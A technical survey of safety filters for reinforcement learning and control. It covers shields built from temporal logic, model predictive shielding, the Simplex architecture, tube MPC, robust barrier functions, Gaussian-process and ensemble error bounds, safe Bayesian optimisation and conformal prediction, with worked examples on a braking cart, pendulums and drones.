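Some safety rules concern sequences of events, so no set of forbidden positions or speeds can express them directly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Whenever the controller opens or closes the inlet valve, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The paper expresses such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step".

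A *shield* is a filter that enforces a rule of this kind. Its designer also supplies an *abstraction*, a model with finitely many states that covers everything the real system can do. In the tank's abstraction, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. The abstraction can omit the heater's energy use, even though the learning agent's task is to save energy.

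A program then computes the shield as follows:

1. It translates the rule into a finite automaton, a machine that keeps track of whatever the rule depends on, such as how long ago the valve moved.
2. It combines the automaton with the abstraction into a game. At each turn the environment chooses what happens, within the limits of the abstraction, and the controller chooses an action. The controller loses if the rule is ever broken.
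3. It finds the *winning region*, the states from which the controller can avoid losing forever. To do so, it removes the states in which the rule is already broken, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state, and continues until nothing more drops out.
4. In each remaining state, it permits exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region whatever the environment does.

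The winning region is the finite counterpart of the largest safe set. The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because a closed valve cannot reopen for three seconds, during which water may flow out.

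The shield can act before or after the learning agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. If it acts after, it replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one, and it must stay in place once training ends because the agent may never learn to avoid forbidden actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the combined system always obeys the rule and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

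Both results depend on the abstraction. In the game, the controller wins if anything happens that the abstraction excludes, so the guarantee no longer holds if, say, a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second. A coarse abstraction also makes the shield block actions that are harmless in the real environment.

In a simulation of a car learning to drive around a block, the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded agent never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. Computing the shield took two seconds.

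If every action carries some risk, the winning region may be empty. A *probabilistic shield* instead limits the probability of breaking the rule. One way to build it is to give each state an upper bound on the probability of an eventual violation, and to permit an action only if the average bound of the possible next states is no higher than the current state's bound. Suppose the current bound is 2%, and an action leads to a state with a 1% bound with probability 90% and to one with a 10% bound otherwise. The average is 1.9%, so the shield permits the action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for finite abstractions, that a shield built from suitable bounds always leaves an action available. If the bound at the start is at most p, the system obeys the rule with probability at least 1 − p.

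This probability covers the whole run. Other methods limit the risk at each step, so the risks add up over the run. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) sums the tolerances of the individual steps to get its overall guarantee. With a tolerance of 0.01% per step and two steps a second, the sum reaches 100% in under an hour and a half, after which there is no guarantee.

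### Checking a single backup manoeuvre

*Model predictive shielding* combines a learned controller with a fallback controller and requires neither a grid nor a finite abstraction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) assumes a known, deterministic model. Its fallback controller has a recovery policy, which tries to bring the machine to rest at a safe point, and an equilibrium policy, which then keeps it there. A state is *recoverable* if the fallback controller reaches such a point within N steps without leaving the allowed set.

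At each step, the shield predicts the state that the learned controller's action would produce, then simulates the fallback controller from that state to check whether the state is recoverable. If it is, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts for that step.

The cart's recovery policy is full braking. At 3 m and 4 m/s, the shield lets the learned controller coast, because full braking from the next state would still stop the cart at 9 m, short of the wall. Half a second later, the shield rejects coasting and brakes, because after another half-second of coasting, full braking would carry the cart past the wall.

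Bastani proves by induction that the machine stays recoverable. The shield uses the learned controller only when its next state is recoverable. Otherwise the fallback controller takes one step along a path that the shield has already checked, and the rest of that path still ends at a safe point. The recovery policy can therefore be anything, even a neural network trained by trial and error. A poor policy makes the shield intervene more often but does not make the machine unsafe. The check can also have a time limit, provided the shield treats an unfinished simulation as a failure.

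Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. The cart had to travel to the right with the pole within 0.15 radians of vertical. Over runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned controller was always safe without a shield and travelled farther than the shielded one. Over 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded controller visited were safe, while the shielded system remained safe. With a version of the shield that had no recovery policy, the cart also stayed safe but hardly moved.

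The proof does not strictly cover this test, because Bastani used a polynomial approximation of the dynamics to calculate the region where the equilibrium policy can balance the pole. Bastani acknowledges that the guarantee does not hold for such approximations, though they were accurate enough in practice.

The fallback controller's actions can also waste time, because the controller does not account for the task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces them with a short plan that makes progress on the task and passes only through recoverable states.

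Switching to a trusted controller is an older idea. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture*, which lets engineers run complex or newly upgraded control software without trusting it. A simple, well-tested controller runs alongside, and its designers work out in advance a region of states in which it can keep the machine safe. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves that region. Model predictive shielding also switches to a trusted controller, but it checks the current state by simulation, so designers don't have to work out the region beforehand.

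Wabersich and colleagues included a switching filter of this type in their pendulum simulation. The trusted controller was a standard linear one, and its region was an ellipse small enough for the controller to stay within the motor's torque limit. The pendulum stayed safe, but the ellipse covered only a small part of the allowed set, and the commands chattered whenever the desired signal pushed the pendulum to the ellipse's edge. In theory, such a filter could switch infinitely often in a finite time. To prevent this, the trusted controller stayed active for at least a hundredth of a second after each switch to it.

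### How the methods compare

| Method | Model required | Safe set | Work at each step | Fallback controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Full dynamics, with few state variables | The largest possible, up to numerical error | Look up a value | The calculation produces one |
| Control barrier function | Dynamics for which the designer can find h | Depends on h, and usually smaller | Solve a small optimisation problem | No separate one |
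| Finite-model shield | A finite abstraction that covers all real behaviour | The largest that the abstraction permits | Look up the permitted actions | No separate one |
| Model predictive shielding | A simulator of the dynamics | States from which the fallback recovers within N steps | Simulate up to N steps | The designer supplies one |
| Simplex | Enough to verify the trusted controller | The trusted controller's verified region, often small | Check whether the state is in the region | The designer supplies one |

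Hsu and colleagues show that one theorem covers all these types of safety filter. A filter keeps the machine safe forever if three conditions hold. First, the filter approves an action only if the fallback controller could keep the machine safe afterwards. Second, whenever the fallback's own action would pass this test, the action the filter sends to the machine also passes. Third, the machine starts in a state where the fallback's action passes. The theorem applies to CBF filters even though nobody designs a fallback for them, because the action that raises h fastest serves as the fallback.

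The fallback therefore need not be good at the task, and may never have to act, but its quality determines how much freedom the controller has. Model predictive shielding would intervene exactly when the reachability filter does if it had the best possible fallback and the largest safe set, but it intervenes earlier with a weak fallback. A predictive safety filter falls between these two cases because it is not limited to one manoeuvre.

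## Guarantees that assume a known bound on model error

The proofs so far require an exact model. A proof can still hold for an inexact model if the designer knows a limit on the model's error, called the *model-error bound*, and the controller meets the constraints for every error within that limit.

The model assumes the brakes slow the cart by 2 m/s². Suppose rain can weaken them by up to 25%, so the true deceleration is between 1.5 and 2 m/s². The designer replaces the safe set p + v²/4 ≤ 10 with the smaller set p + v²/3 ≤ 10, from which the cart can stop in time even with the weakest brakes the bound permits. Full braking keeps the cart in this set, because stronger brakes only stop it sooner. At 10 m from the wall, the highest certified speed falls from 6.3 to 5.5 m/s. In dry conditions, the cart would stop from 5.5 m/s with 2.5 m to spare.

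If ice weakens the brakes by 50%, the theorem's assumption is false and its guarantee doesn't apply. A cart certified at 5.5 m/s then needs 15 m to stop, 5 m more than it has, and hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s.

### Tube MPC

A planner must also account for errors that build up over its horizon. Suppose slopes and gusts can change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction. If the cart follows a fixed sequence of actions, its position can be off by up to 0.9 m after three seconds and 3.6 m after six. A planner that allowed for all of this error would reject many plans that are safe because the cart will measure and correct its position along the way.

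*Tube MPC* takes those corrections into account. It has three parts:

1. The planner computes a *nominal plan*, using the model as if there were no errors.
2. A feedback rule, fixed in advance, steers the machine back towards the nominal plan. The cart's rule could be to brake an extra 1 m/s² for every metre it is ahead of the plan, and an extra 2 m/s² for every 1 m/s it is too fast. If the rule acts continuously, the cart is never more than 0.2 m from its planned position.
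3. The planner tightens the constraints to leave room for the deviations and the corrections. The nominal plan must stop by 9.8 m instead of 10 m. The corrections can need about 0.25 m/s² of braking, so the nominal plan may use only about 1.75 m/s².

The *tube* is the region around the nominal plan in which the true state must lie. It also fixes the proof of recursive feasibility, which failed when the machine did not reach exactly the predicted state x(1). The next nominal plan may start from x(1) instead of the measured state, as long as the measured state lies in the tube around x(1). The rest of the old plan can then still be used.

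Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, describe the tube by a single number, its size r, which the planner predicts along with the nominal plan. In simplified notation,

dr/dt = −(ρ − L)·r + G·m + E

Here ρ is the rate at which feedback shrinks a deviation, and L accounts for how quickly the unknown part of the dynamics can vary from state to state. The term m is the model-error bound at the planned state, G converts it into the units of the tube size r, and E covers outside disturbances. Each constraint g ≤ 0 on the nominal plan becomes g + c·r ≤ 0, where c reflects how strongly that constraint depends on the state. If ρ exceeds L, the tube settles at a finite size. The planner can keep the tube narrow by choosing a route through states where m is small.

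### Robust barrier conditions

A barrier filter can make the same kind of allowance. Suppose the cart's true acceleration may differ from the commanded one by up to 0.5 m/s², which at full braking is the 25% loss again. The condition dh/dt ≥ −ch must now hold for every error in that range. With the original h = 10 − p − v²/4, it becomes

a ≤ −2.5 + 2ch/v

At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, this demands braking at 2.5 m/s², which the cart cannot do. The designer has to shrink the safe set as well. With h = 10 − p − v²/3, the condition is

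a ≤ −2 + 1.5ch/v

and the brakes can always meet it. With c = 1, a cart at the start of the track moving at 5 m/s must brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder. The original filter would have required only 0.5 m/s².

This is a *robust* CBF. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a filter can stay just as cautious however much data is gathered in use, because the set of errors is fixed. An *adaptive* CBF instead estimates the unknown quantities, here the strength of the brakes, during operation. Its weakness is that the estimate needs time to catch up after a sudden change.

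### The norm bound for Gaussian processes

A bound on a learned model's error has to come from an assumption about the function the model is learning, because the data cover only finitely many states. For a physical effect, such as rain weakening a brake, the manufacturer may be able to provide the bound.

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) write the next state as the prediction of a known model plus an unknown error e(x, u), which a Gaussian process learns from data. They note that reliable estimates of an arbitrary e are impossible in general, so they explicitly assume that e belongs to a particular family of functions, a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), and that its norm in that space is at most a known number B.

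The family depends on the Gaussian process's *kernel*, which sets how similar the values of e at two states should be. A common kernel is a bell-shaped bump with a chosen length scale. The RKHS then contains weighted sums of such bumps, with positive or negative weights, and the limits of those sums.

The norm measures the size and roughness of the result. A single bump of height 3 has norm 3. Bumps of heights 3 and 4, placed far apart, have norm 5, because the squares of their heights add up to the square of the norm. Fine detail has a large norm for its height, because it takes large bumps that nearly cancel. For example, a bump of height 10 and an upside-down one a fifth of a length scale away leave a wiggle 1.2 high with norm 2, whereas a single bump of that height has norm 1.2. If e is the braking the cart loses at each point of the track, the norm bound limits how severe and how abrupt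 a wet patch can be.

Given this assumption, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all states and actions at once:

|e(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ β·σ(x, u)

β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the Gaussian process predicts, λ describes the measurement noise, and γ measures how much the data could reveal about e. A larger B widens the interval everywhere.

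Koller and colleagues turn these intervals into a tube of ellipsoids. For each planned step, they move the current ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the known model, then enlarge it by the Gaussian-process interval and an allowance for the approximation error. Every ellipsoid must lie within the constraints, and the last must lie in a terminal set. If the planner finds no new plan, the machine falls back on the old one, as with a predictive safety filter. Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine meets its constraints at every step over an infinite horizon.

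In their simulation, an upright pendulum gathers data about its own dynamics. They set β to 2 instead of using the proven value, which can be conservative. Even so, the tubes limited the useful planning horizon. A horizon of four steps gathered the most information, while at five the final ellipsoid was so large that the planner became too cautious. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) write in their review, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, that researchers typically choose β by a rule of thumb because the formulas for it depend on quantities that are usually unknown.

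### Lipschitz constants and ensembles

A *Lipschitz constant* L limits how fast a function can change, so its values at two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose a test at the 4 m mark finds that the cart's brakes lose 10% of their strength, and the loss can change by at most 5 percentage points per metre. At 6 m the loss is then at most 20%, or 22% if the test can be wrong by 2 points. Someone who knows the track may be able to judge whether 5 points per metre is realistic, but could hardly judge an RKHS norm. If the loss jumps at the sharp edge of an oil spill, however, it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

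Neural ensembles have no comparable formula for their error. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, derive a tube from one by restricting where the filter may plan. Each of five networks predicts the next state and the amount of random noise in it. For a single state variable, their certainty measure is

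noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' predictions)

The measure is close to 1 where the networks agree. The *certain set* contains the states and actions where the measure's average over the state variables exceeds a threshold. Every predicted state must stay in that set.

Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that, inside the certain set, the ensemble is unbiased (its average prediction equals the true average) and never underestimates the noise. They also assume known limits on how sharply the dynamics and the noise vary. From these assumptions, they prove that their ellipsoids contain every state the system can reach. The proof depends most on the assumption of no bias, because it treats agreement between networks as evidence of accuracy, and networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

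In a test of the theorem on a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it, the ellipsoids contained all 100,000 runs. The model was well trained, and the noise limit and smoothness constants were given.

Frauenknecht and colleagues used a simpler filter in their benchmark tests. It ignores the error of the linear approximation, has no feedback rule, and checks certainty only along the nominal plan. They acknowledge that these simplifications break the guarantee. They also set the size of the tube by trial and error. For a simulated drone with 12 state variables, the best setting corresponded to an ellipsoid that would hold only 40% of the predicted outcomes. There were still fewer constraint violations during training than with an earlier ensemble filter that had no certainty check. On the cart with a pole, the simpler filter failed to find a plan in 0.75% of training steps, compared with 7.15%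 for the earlier filter.

### Whether data can confirm the bound

The most direct test of the norm assumption comes from *safe Bayesian optimisation*, in which an algorithm tunes a machine by trying out settings, but may try only those that keep performance above a safety threshold. The standard algorithm, SafeOpt, uses the same kind of Gaussian-process interval as Koller and colleagues. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 artificial functions whose norm they had set to 10. When they used the proven formula, they set the maximum allowed failure probability to 1%.

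| Setting | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a safety violation, average | Runs with a safety violation, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% |
| Proven formula, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% |
| Proven formula, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Proven formula, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |

The theorem guarantees a rate of at most 1% for each function. With an assumed norm of 2.5, the rate averaged 0.86% across functions but exceeded 13% on the worst one. Assuming too high a norm is safe, but it prevents most runs from starting. Even with the true norm, almost a third could not start.

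A user therefore needs a fairly accurate value for the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive one from realistic prior knowledge. They reviewed the mathematical characterisations of the norm and found that those suited to computation generally yield only lower bounds. The norm of a function fitted to measurements does not account for the true function's behaviour between them. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about typical engineering knowledge. The user must also assume a kernel. If its length scale is wrong, the true function may not belong to the RKHS, and then no value of B is correct.

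Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing the norm with a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise. Their version of the algorithm, LoSBO, had no violations on the same functions, and only about 0.02% of its runs never started. Its guarantee is also deterministic. In these tests, however, they calculated each Lipschitz constant from the true function and added 10%, so the algorithm always had a correct and fairly tight bound. A real user does not have the true function. Estimating the constant by experiment does not solve this, because the experiments must be safe before the constant is known.

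Other papers do try to estimate the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) does so from data gathered during the run and assumes only that the function belongs to the RKHS. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the complete algorithm. It also argues, against LoSBO, that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. Its estimate uses the *scenario approach*, which examines many random cases, discards a few, and bounds the chance that another case drawn the same way would break the limit. Such a guarantee seems to replace the assumption of a known norm bound with the assumption that the true function resembles the randomly drawn functions.

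Data can refute an assumed bound on model error but cannot confirm it. If a cart's brakes are assumed to lose at most 25% of their force, one run with a 30% loss disproves the bound, but a thousand runs with losses below 20% do not rule out a 50% loss on ice. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data, does not require such a bound.

### Bounds that shrink during use

A bound wide enough to be credible at the start may be much too wide once the machine has gathered data, but updating it can break recursive feasibility. New measurements shift a Gaussian process's mean as well as narrowing its interval, so the new interval may not lie inside the old one. A plan that met the constraints before the update may then violate them.

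Dubied and colleagues solve this by keeping earlier models and intersecting their intervals. Suppose the first model bounds the brakes' loss at the 6 m mark between 5% and 25%, and a later one between 15% and 30%. If both intervals are correct, the loss lies between 15% and 25%. Adding a model therefore never widens the combined bound. The planner may also base its nominal plan on any weighted combination of the models' means, so it can still reproduce the old plan. Dubied and colleagues prove recursive feasibility, constraint satisfaction and convergence of the nominal plan to the target, all with a probability the user chooses.

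In their simulation, a drone flew over a hill, and the model had to learn how the air pushed back from the ground. The version that learned in flight reached its target region 6% sooner than one that used only the 52 initial measurements, and its tracking cost was 9% lower. The tube was also much tighter than the tube from Koller and colleagues' method, which grew exponentially on this drone until the calculation failed about one second into the prediction.

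The theorem still assumes a known norm bound, a known range for the slope of the unknown function, and a feedback rule that shrinks deviations at a guaranteed rate. In the simulation, Dubied and colleagues set β to 3 and took the range of slopes from the true function. They concede that a rigorous norm bound that is not too cautious is generally hard to obtain, and suggest adding a margin to an estimate from data. If the assumed norm is too small, the intersection may exclude the truth. Sometimes the intervals will not overlap, which would reveal that something is wrong. The method also assumes that the unknown function stays the same, so if the track freezes, the measurements from the wet track still constrain the bound.

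*LBA-CBF*, from October 2026, addresses such sudden changes. AL-Sunni and colleagues replace the single model with a bank of candidates, each with different values for quantities such as wind or payload. At every step the filter does the following:

1. It scores each candidate by how well it would have predicted the last few measured movements.
2. It keeps every candidate whose error is within a tolerance of the best.
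3. It makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies the barrier condition for all the candidates it has kept.

The cart's bank could contain brake losses of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If the cart brakes fully for half a second and slows by 0.7 m/s, the 30% candidate fits best. The filter might also keep 20% and 40%, and would then have to be safe for a loss of 40%. While the cart coasts, its motion does not depend on brake loss, so once earlier braking has dropped out of the scoring window, all the candidates fit equally well and the filter keeps them all. The filter relies on the best fit alone if the tolerance is zero, and becomes a robust CBF for the whole bank if the tolerance is very large.

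AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe under four conditions. The bank must always contain a candidate that is at least as conservative about safety as the true dynamics. The tolerance must be large enough to keep that candidate. An action that satisfies all the barrier conditions must exist at every step. For barrier functions built from a chain of derivatives, a change in the dynamics must not itself push the machine out of the set that the chain defines. The filter cannot check the first two conditions during operation because it cannot identify the conservative candidate. AL-Sunni and colleagues chose the tolerance by experiment, and it was zero in their hardware tests.

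In simulation, a drone had to descend through five gates while the wind reversed without warning three times and an unknown payload added 30% to its mass. LBA-CBF reached the goal safely from all 26 random starting points. Three adaptive filters succeeded in 62%, 62% and 88% of runs, and their collisions happened after the filter found no permitted action and passed the controller's command through unchanged. With the robust CBF, the drone never hit an obstacle, but it never reached the goal either, because it left the arena within 0.35 seconds and did not return. In tests with a small real drone flying past an obstacle in a fan's wind, LBA-CBF kept the drone clear in all eight flights. The same filter with a fixed model let the drone break the safety limit in six of eight.

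The simulated comparison favours LBA-CBF in one respect, because the filter's bank of 11,341 models included the payload as an unknown and covered winds up to 4.7 times the true strength, while the adaptive filters' models treated every error as an outside force. A bank that omits the true conditions gives no such protection. If the cart's bank ends at a 40% loss of braking and ice causes a 50% loss, the filter will settle on 40%. Its tolerance is relative to the best candidate, so it keeps the least inaccurate model, however poor that model's predictions are.

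## Statistical guarantees from calibration data

Conformal prediction replaces the assumed bound on model error with a threshold computed from measured errors. The engineer chooses a probability, such as 95%, and the method finds a threshold that a new error will stay below with at least that probability. It works with any model, including a neural network whose errors have no known limit. But the guarantee requires the new error to arise under the same conditions as the measured ones, and a planner can change those conditions by acting on its own predictions.

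### From held-out errors to a threshold

The most widely used version is *split conformal prediction*. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that works as follows for the cart's stopping distance:

1. Engineers fit a model that predicts where the cart will stop after full braking.
2. They brake the cart in 99 further runs that played no part in the fitting, and record how far past the predicted point it stops each time.
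3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest as the threshold, say 0.6 m. With n runs and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error.
4. On a new run, they allow for the cart stopping up to 0.6 m past the predicted point.

If nothing distinguishes the new run from the 99 calibration runs, its error is within the threshold with probability at least 95%. The new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and in that case it does not exceed the threshold. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces a large threshold, so the cart has to stay far from the wall.

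The 95% *coverage*, the share of new errors within the threshold, is an average over conditions, so the misses may all occur under the same condition. If 4% of the runs are on ice, a threshold that holds on every dry run and fails on every icy one still has 96% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every individual input without further assumptions.

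The coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. According to a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates, about one in twenty sets of 99 runs will produce a threshold that covers less than 91% of future runs. With 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

### How much data a long run needs

A planner's error threshold must hold at every step of a run. Since the risks of the steps add up, the simplest way to ensure this is to divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. For a 5% chance of failure over 50 steps, each step is allowed a 0.1% chance.

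With 999 calibration points, the rule then selects the 999th smallest error, which is the largest. With 998 points, the rule still requires the 999th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite and the planner has to treat every position of the cart as possible. An hour of driving at two steps a second has 7,200 steps, and the same 5% would require at least 143,999 points.

Engineers can instead treat a whole run as one data point and record its largest error. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) use this kind of score in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. For a 5% failure chance per run, 19 calibration runs are enough for a finite threshold. At 50 steps each, these runs contain 950 transitions, so the method saves little data, but it allows any dependence between errors within a run.

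### How a planner breaks exchangeability

The ranking argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration errors and the new error would not change their joint probabilities. Runs drawn independently under the same conditions satisfy this assumption, but successive steps of a single run generally do not, because each state depends on the one before. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) rejects the assumption for states and actions in trajectories for this reason.

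Scoring whole runs removes that difficulty, but the planner creates another because it chooses which states to visit. It searches for plans that perform well under the model, and some may do so because the model is wrong about them. Prediction errors along the chosen plan can then be larger than those along the plans in the calibration data.

The threshold also affects how the cart drives, which in turn affects the errors. Suppose the engineers calibrate with a controller that never exceeds 3 m/s and obtain a threshold of 0.2 m. This small margin lets the planner approach the wall at 5 m/s, where the brakes overheat and the errors grow. If the engineers recalibrate at 5 m/s, the larger threshold makes the planner slow down, and the new data no longer describe how the cart drives. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the same circular dependence between a car and a pedestrian, whose decision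 to cross depends on how the car drives. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call this *endogenous distribution shift*, recalibrate repeatedly, and give conditions under which the process settles.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues seek a guarantee that holds while the plan is still changing. They run the current plan several times, compute a threshold from those runs, and enlarge it by the most that the next change of plan could alter the pedestrian's path. To calculate this margin, they need a limit on how sharply the pedestrian reacts to the car and an initial threshold already known to be safe. The method therefore again relies on an assumed bound, this time on the pedestrian's reactions rather than the model's error.

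Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, give more weight to calibration points near the planned state. Their guarantee falls short of the chosen probability by a *coverage gap* that depends on how much the errors at those points differ from the errors at the planned state. To limit the gap, they assume that the distribution of errors changes gradually from state to state. In simulation, a drone flew around a sphere surrounded by a thin shell of stronger downward acceleration that was absent from the training data. Their planner succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 for one that did not account for model error. The guaranteed probability also falls with each replanning step. With their setting of 0.1/15 per step, it reaches zero after 150 steps even without a coverage gap.

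### SLS², a full system built on calibration

*SLS²*, the system presented in *Pixels to Proofs*, uses conformal prediction to plan safely from camera images. Its encoder, the network that compresses the images, reduces each one to 5 or 12 numbers in the tasks with safety constraints. The latent state consists of these numbers and their change since the previous image. The system calibrates three things:

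- **Prediction errors.** Half of the calibration transitions determine the shape of an ellipsoid around the predicted state. The other half determine its size, using the split conformal rule.
- **The constraint.** A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states break a rule such as a height limit. Images that do break it determine how high a score the planner must require before it treats a state as safe.
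- **The familiar region.** A larger ellipsoid contains 90% of the calibration states, and the planner must stay inside it.

The planner is a form of tube MPC that optimises the feedback rule together with the nominal plan. The tube, built from the error ellipsoids, must lie within the familiar region and satisfy the learned constraint. *Pixels to Proofs* proves that the latent state stays in the tube for the length of one plan with at least the chosen probability. The proof assumes that the errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors and that the planner's ellipsoids are large enough for the states the robot actually reaches. It also linearises the dynamics around the nominal plan without accounting for the resulting approximation error.

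The safety tests used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-joint arm had to reach a pose without folding its second link back too far. In Cube, an arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. In Rope, two arms had to carry a rope over a bump. Each method had about 35 runs per task, with these shares of runs breaking the constraint:

| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
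| SLS² | 0% | 5.7% | 0% |
| Learned constraint and familiar region, no tube | 0% | 69.4% | 30.6% |
| Learned constraint only | 0% | 75.0% | 22.2% |
| Reachability filter learned in latent space | 0% | 100% | 62.9% |
| Penalty for leaving known safe states | 100% | 100% | 42.9% |
| No safety measure | 100% | 100% | 45.7% |

The tube accounted for most of the difference. Adding the familiar region without the tube changed the outcome of only two or three runs, and the changes went in opposite directions on Cube and Rope. SLS² reached the goal in 89% of Rope runs, compared with at least 92% for the methods without a tube.

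These results are stronger evidence for the method than for its guarantee. Zero violations in 35 runs are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%. For Rope, the permitted miss rate was 40%. Even if that rate covers a whole ten-step plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube. The robot did far better than that, perhaps because it can leave the tube without touching the bump. The theorem also covers only one plan of five or ten steps, whereas the controller replans at every step of a longer run.

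Another weakness is that the calibration data come from the same expert rollouts that trained the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the usual proof for split conformal prediction assumes training data independent of both the calibration data and the new point. A model can be more accurate on rollouts it was trained on than on new ones, which would make the ellipsoids too small. The planner also moves differently from the experts. In Cube, training gave the arm a tendency to lift the cube, which the height limit is meant to prevent. Staying in the familiar region keeps the planner near states in the data, but does not make it visit them with the same frequency as the experts. The hardware test with a real rope cannot resolve these concerns because it ran the planner without safety constraints.

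### Adjusting the threshold during use

*Adaptive conformal inference* needs no exchangeability. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold after every observation. Let α be the target miss rate and α_t a working miss rate that starts at α. At each step:

1. The threshold is the (1 − α_t) quantile of the errors so far.
2. The machine moves, and the new error either exceeds the threshold (err_t = 1) or does not (err_t = 0).
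3. The working rate becomes α_t + λ(α − err_t), where λ is a step size.

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which tends to raise the next threshold. A step without a miss raises the working rate by 0.01, so four such steps offset one miss.

The proof takes two lines. If the working rate falls below 0, the threshold is infinite and a miss is impossible, so the rate rises again. If it exceeds 1, every step counts as a miss and the rate falls. It therefore always lies between −λ and 1 + λ. But the working rate is also its starting value plus λ times the difference between the target number of misses and the actual number, so that difference has a limit too. Over T steps the average miss rate differs from α by at most

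(max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

This guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, even one that an adversary chooses. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility with a 90% coverage target. A fixed rule failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive rule's coverage over two-year windows stayed near the target.

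A long-run average miss rate is of little use to a cart, because the misses can all occur in a row. Suppose the cart shuttles along its track for 100 half-second steps with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. For the first 80 steps each error is smaller than the last, so there are no misses and the working rate climbs to 1, which lowers the threshold. Then the track freezes, and the last 20 errors are all larger than any on the dry track. All 20 exceed the threshold, which has fallen too far to recover in time. The average miss rate is exactly the 20% target, but the filter has relied on a threshold that was too low at every step of the last ten seconds.

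*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) shows that a guarantee on average coverage is weak, because a rule that ignores the data can meet the target. The rule uses the largest possible threshold on a fraction 1 − α of the steps and a threshold of zero on the rest. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) points out that a guarantee for each individual step requires some assumption about the data.

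### The bound for a latent safety filter

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the adaptive rule in a safety filter for a latent world model. The filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the next observation. It evaluates the proposed action by the lowest safety value in a ball around the next prediction, with the adaptive threshold as the radius.

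An infinite radius would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical, so Cao and Bansal cap it. For each of 100 calibration runs, they find the radius that contains 90% of the errors, then set the cap at the 95% quantile of those radii. The cap reintroduces the assumption of exchangeability, because it is large enough only if a new run resembles the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's recovery actions can break this assumption if the calibration runs contain no such actions.

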